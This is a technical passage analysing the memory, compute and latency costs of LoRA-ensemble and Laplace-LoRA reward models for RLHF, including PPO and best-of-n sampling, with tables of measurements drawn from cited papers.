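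*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* lists 4.483 million weights for the same model. This count is higher because it includes an adapter on the layer that predicts the next token, which a reward model doesn't have. Yang and colleagues mention "roughly 6 million" for their Laplace-LoRA experiments, which seems too high for the matrices they describe.

Larger adapters are still small next to the backbone. Zhai and colleagues trained 1.25% as many weights as full fine-tuning would on Llama2-7B and 4.53% on the smaller OPT model. Both percentages are consistent with five rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices, which would take 168 MB on Llama2-7B. At rank 256, where *POETS* found more diversity among policies, five adapters would add only 1.3 GB.

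The saving matters most when all the members must be in memory together. In best-of-n sampling, a developer can save the responses and score them with one model after another. PPO needs rewards throughout training, and it also needs the policy, a frozen copy of the starting policy and usually a value network, which predicts the reward a partial response will earn. If these three models have 7 billion parameters each, their weights take 40 GB. Three separate reward models would add 40 GB, compared with 13.5 GB for three adapters on one backbone. Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with separate models because of this memory requirement.

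### Training the members

Full training needs much more memory than storing the weights, because it also keeps a gradient for each weight and the optimiser's two running averages, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. At 16 bits, the total for Llama2-7B is 54 GB, not counting the intermediate results that backpropagation needs. Training one adapter takes 13.5 GB for the frozen backbone and, even at 32 bits, about 67 MB for the adapter's weights, gradients and running averages.

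Training a LoRA adapter takes only about a third less arithmetic than training the full model. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. Backpropagation takes two more to carry the gradient back through the layers and another two to compute the weight gradients. Adapter training skips nearly all of the weight-gradient computation, but it still carries the gradient through the frozen layers. Training five adapters therefore takes about $5 \times 4/6 = 3.3$ times the arithmetic of training one full model.

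The two-phase recipe of Zhang and colleagues changes these figures. Its first phase trains the whole transformer, so its peak memory is that of full training. If the two datasets contain equal numbers of tokens and one full training pass through either counts as one unit of compute, three separate models take 6 units, the output-layer ensemble takes 2, and the adapter ensemble takes $1 + 3 \times 2/3 = 3$. With five members, separate models take 10 units and the adapter ensemble takes 4.3.

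Ensemble members with separate losses can train one after another, so training an ensemble of any size needs no more memory than training one member. This is harder with UP-RLHF, because its loss depends on the mean reward of all five adapters. The simplest implementation keeps the intermediate results of all five members until the backward pass. An implementation can instead compute the mean first and then repeat each member's forward pass before its backward pass, which increases the arithmetic by half.

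UP-RLHF also computes a nuclear norm for each adapted matrix, but Zhai and colleagues do not report how long this takes. For five rank-8 adapters, each norm requires the singular values of a $40 \times 4{,}096$ matrix, which takes roughly $40^2 \times 4{,}096 = 6.6$ million multiplications times a small constant. For all 64 matrices, the total is 0.4 billion times that constant. By comparison, one token's forward pass takes 6.7 billion multiplications, and a training step processes hundreds or thousands of tokens. Any noticeable slowdown probably comes from running many small decompositions in sequence, which uses a GPU inefficiently.

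### Measured training costs

The number of extra weights poorly predicts memory use and time. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* compares BLoB and ScalaBL on Qwen2.5 models with rank-8 adapters, trained on the small Winogrande set on one 80 GB GPU.

| Model and method | Weights beyond ordinary LoRA | Peak memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ScalaBL | 912 | 22.79 GB | 1,050 s |
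| 7B, BLoB | about 1.6 million | 23.47 GB | 1,064 s |
| 32B, ScalaBL | 2,064 | 72.36 GB | 2,560 s |
| 32B, BLoB | about 5.3 million | 74.04 GB | 2,740 s |

On the 7B model, ScalaBL adds almost 1,800 times fewer weights than BLoB but uses only 3% less memory and 1% less time. BLoB's extra weights, with their gradients and running averages, account for about 26 MB of the 680 MB difference in memory. The rest may come from Flipout, a technique for drawing different noise for different examples, which BLoB uses and ScalaBL omits.

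Adapter training is often fast enough to make repeated runs practical. Samplawski and colleagues report that a typical run in the Gym takes 5 to 20 minutes, so an ensemble of ten would take between 50 minutes and a little over three hours on one GPU. Training on large preference datasets would take longer.

### Why scoring needs a pass per member

An adapter in an early layer changes the features that every later layer receives. The frozen matrix $W_0$ in the tenth layer is the same for all five ensemble members, but it multiplies a different input for each, so one member's result can't be reused for another. The adapters account for only about 0.06% of the arithmetic in a forward pass.

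The members can share only the layers below the first adapter. If these make up a fraction $f$ of the network, scoring with $k$ members costs

$$f + k(1-f)$$

forward passes. With adapters in the upper half only, five members would cost 3 passes instead of 5. In return, they could no longer disagree about anything that the lower half computes. An output-layer ensemble takes this to its limit, with $f$ close to 1 and a cost of about one pass.

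A GPU can still run the five members together. The software puts five copies of a response in one batch, multiplies them all by $W_0$ in a single operation, and then adds each copy's own small product $BAa$. This takes the same amount of arithmetic as running the members separately, but the GPU reads the backbone's weights from memory once instead of five times. This helps most with small batches, which leave much of the GPU idle. For four responses of 500 tokens, the features passed between layers take 16 MB with one member and 82 MB with five, so batching adds little memory by itself.

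Software that serves many adapters from one backbone can use the same split between a shared matrix product and small individual ones. Such a server normally applies one adapter to each request, so the compute per request stays about the same however many adapters it holds. A reward ensemble runs every response through all its adapters, so its compute per response still grows with $k$.

Samplawski and colleagues measured latency and peak memory on Winogrande questions, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and batches of four. They ran the ten members or samples of each method one after another, so peak memory was nearly the same as for a single adapter. Every method that needed ten passes was much slower than a single adapter, and none of these methods, including BLoB, TFB, ScalaBL and the adapter ensemble, was significantly faster than the others.

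### Merging adapters removes the spread

Merging would avoid the extra passes, but it also removes the disagreement between adapters. A developer can add one adapter's product $BA$ to $W_0$ and then score responses with exactly the same memory and compute as the original network. Doing this for five adapters produces five networks. Either all five stay in memory, which takes 67 GB again, or the software swaps the updates in and out between passes.

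Averaging the updates gives a single network with weights

$$W_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} B_iA_i.$$

Zhang and colleagues mention a related method, WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models instead of combining their predictions. It might keep some of the benefit of averaging, but it needs only one pass per response and returns one reward, so there is no standard deviation to subtract as an uncertainty penalty.

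The merged reward also generally differs from the members' mean reward, because the network isn't linear. Suppose the reward is a layer's output with negative numbers replaced by zero. If one adapter makes the output 2 and another makes it −2, the members' rewards are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging inside the layer gives an output of 0, so the merged reward is 0.

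Averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately can give the wrong update even without such a function. For example, suppose two adapters have one weight in each matrix, with $a = b = 1$ in the first and $a = b = -1$ in the second. Both compute the same update because the product is 1 in each, but the averaged matrices are both zero, so their product is zero too.

The layer formula in the UP-RLHF paper averages the adapters this way. Code that followed it literally would score each response in one pass instead of five, but the uncertainty penalty would always be zero.

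### Fitting the Laplace posterior

After training, Laplace-LoRA must also estimate curvature, which takes a forward pass and at least one backward pass for each example. A question with four options needs several backward passes, but a preference pair needs only one, through the reward difference, because the gradients for its two possible labels are multiples of the same vector.

Yang and colleagues timed 10,000 training steps on Llama2-7B with and without the curvature calculation, which they say they ran every 1,000 steps.

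| Training set | LoRA alone | Extra time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande small | 8,287 s | 155 s (1.9%) | 8.34 → 8.43 GB |
| Winogrande medium | 8,684 s | 155 s (1.8%) | 8.33 → 8.43 GB |
| ARC-Challenge | 10,500 s | 641 s (6.1%) | 8.37 → 8.73 GB |
| ARC-Easy | 10,301 s | 641 s (6.2%) | 8.43 → 8.75 GB |
| OpenBookQA | 9,268 s | 1,258 s (13.6%) | 8.59 → 8.84 GB |
| BoolQ | 16,964 s | 672 s (4.0%) | 10.48 → 10.93 GB |

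Most of the totals are well below the 13.5 GB that the backbone would take at 16 bits, so it was probably stored at 8 bits.

Yang and colleagues estimate the extra time at about 10% and conclude that a single curvature calculation would add around 1%. The timings don't fit these estimates well. The extra time is 155 seconds for both the small and medium Winogrande sets, although the medium set is four times as large. The two ARC sets also have the same extra time, although one is twice as large as the other. At least some of these measurements therefore can't represent complete passes through the data.

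On OpenBookQA, training processed 40,000 examples in 9,268 seconds, or 0.23 seconds each. At that rate, one ordinary training pass through the 4,960 questions would take about 1,150 seconds, close to the 1,258 seconds reported for ten curvature passes. If the 1,258 seconds covered only one curvature pass, the true overhead on this dataset is closer to 14% than 1%.

A safer estimate is that the curvature pass takes about as much compute as one training pass. That adds roughly 12% after eight training passes, as on OpenBookQA, and about 100% after a single pass. In the single-pass case, fitting Laplace-LoRA takes about as much compute as training two adapters, which is still less than training five. Estimating the curvature from a random sample of pairs and scaling it up would take less compute but give a noisier estimate.

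The compressed factors of the Laplace-LoRA posterior take 10.5 MB for all 128 adapter matrices, slightly more than the adapter itself. Without compression, the large factors alone would take 4.3 GB.

### Scoring with the Laplace posterior

Let $G$ be the gradient of a response's reward with respect to one adapter matrix, arranged with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. With $U$ and $L$ from the compressed factors, the matrix contributes

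$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\|G\|^2 - \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\,v^\top K^{-1} v, \qquad v = \mathrm{vec}(U^\top G L),$$

to the variance of the reward, where $K$ is the small $80 \times 80$ matrix from the covariance formula and $v$ has 80 entries. Computing every $v$ takes roughly 42 million multiplications per response, far less than the forward pass for a single token.

Almost all the added compute therefore goes to the backward pass that produces $G$, which takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. A reward model needs only one backward pass because it has a single output, whereas a classifier with four answer options needs a gradient for each of its four outputs. By this count, scoring with a Laplace-LoRA reward model takes about as much compute as scoring with an ensemble of two adapters.

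The operation count does not reflect two practical requirements. Ordinary backpropagation adds up the gradients of all the responses in a batch, but the formula needs each response's gradient separately. The software must either process responses one at a time or hold 8.4 MB of gradients for each, which comes to 0.5 GB for a batch of 64. A backward pass also needs intermediate results that a forward pass could discard. Storing just the features between layers takes 131 MB for a 500-token response, and the results inside each layer add considerably more.

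These costs may help explain why measurements of Laplace-LoRA's memory seem to disagree. Yang and colleagues report an increase of 1 to 5% over adapter training, which already stores intermediate results for backpropagation. Samplawski and colleagues compared memory at prediction time, when the other methods need only forward passes. Laplace-LoRA used far more memory than any of them, and the gap widened with model size. It was also slower than a single adapter, as expected from its extra backward pass.

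*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* reports that Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory with a 32-billion-parameter model on an 80 GB GPU, even with a batch size of 1 and 8-bit weights. Those weights take up about 32 GB. A reward model might need less memory because it has one output and no adapter on a layer as wide as the vocabulary.

### The cost within PPO and best-of-n sampling

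Reward scoring is one of several steps in PPO. If the policy, value network and reward model each have 7 billion parameters, generating a response takes as much arithmetic as one forward pass. Processing the response with the starting policy, the value network and the reward model takes one pass each. One training update takes the equivalent of three passes for the policy and three for the value network, bringing the total to 10. Scoring with five adapters raises the total to 14, and scoring with Laplace-LoRA raises it to 11. If PPO reuses each response for four updates, the total is 28 with one reward model, 32 with five adapters and 29 with Laplace-LoRA.

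The increase in running time should be smaller than these counts suggest, because generation is slow for its amount of arithmetic. The policy produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the policy's weights again for each one. A 500-token response takes 500 such steps, while a reward model processes the whole response at once. If scoring with one reward model takes a share $s$ of the running time, then $k$ adapters multiply the total by

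$$1 + (k-1)s.$$

At $s = 5\%$, for example, five adapters would make the run 20% longer, and Laplace-LoRA would make it about 5% longer. The share $s$ varies with response length, hardware and network sizes, so a developer would need to measure it in a run with one reward model.

Scoring takes a larger share of the compute in best-of-n sampling because there are no training updates. If the policy is as large as the reward model, generation and scoring require the same amount of arithmetic, so using five adapters instead of one triples the total, and using Laplace-LoRA increases it by half.

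Laplace-LoRA can avoid most of that increase without changing which response wins. Its penalty can only lower a reward, so a response whose unpenalised reward is below the best penalised score so far cannot be selected. Suppose the four highest rewards among 200 responses are 5.0, 4.6, 4.1 and 3.2, and the penalties for the first three are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, giving penalised scores of 3.5, 3.7 and 3.5. None of the remaining 197 responses can beat 3.7, so three backward passes are enough. An adapter ensemble can use the same shortcut with the minimum rule, since the minimum is never higher than the first member's reward, but not with the mean or the lower confidence bound, because another member's reward may be much higher.
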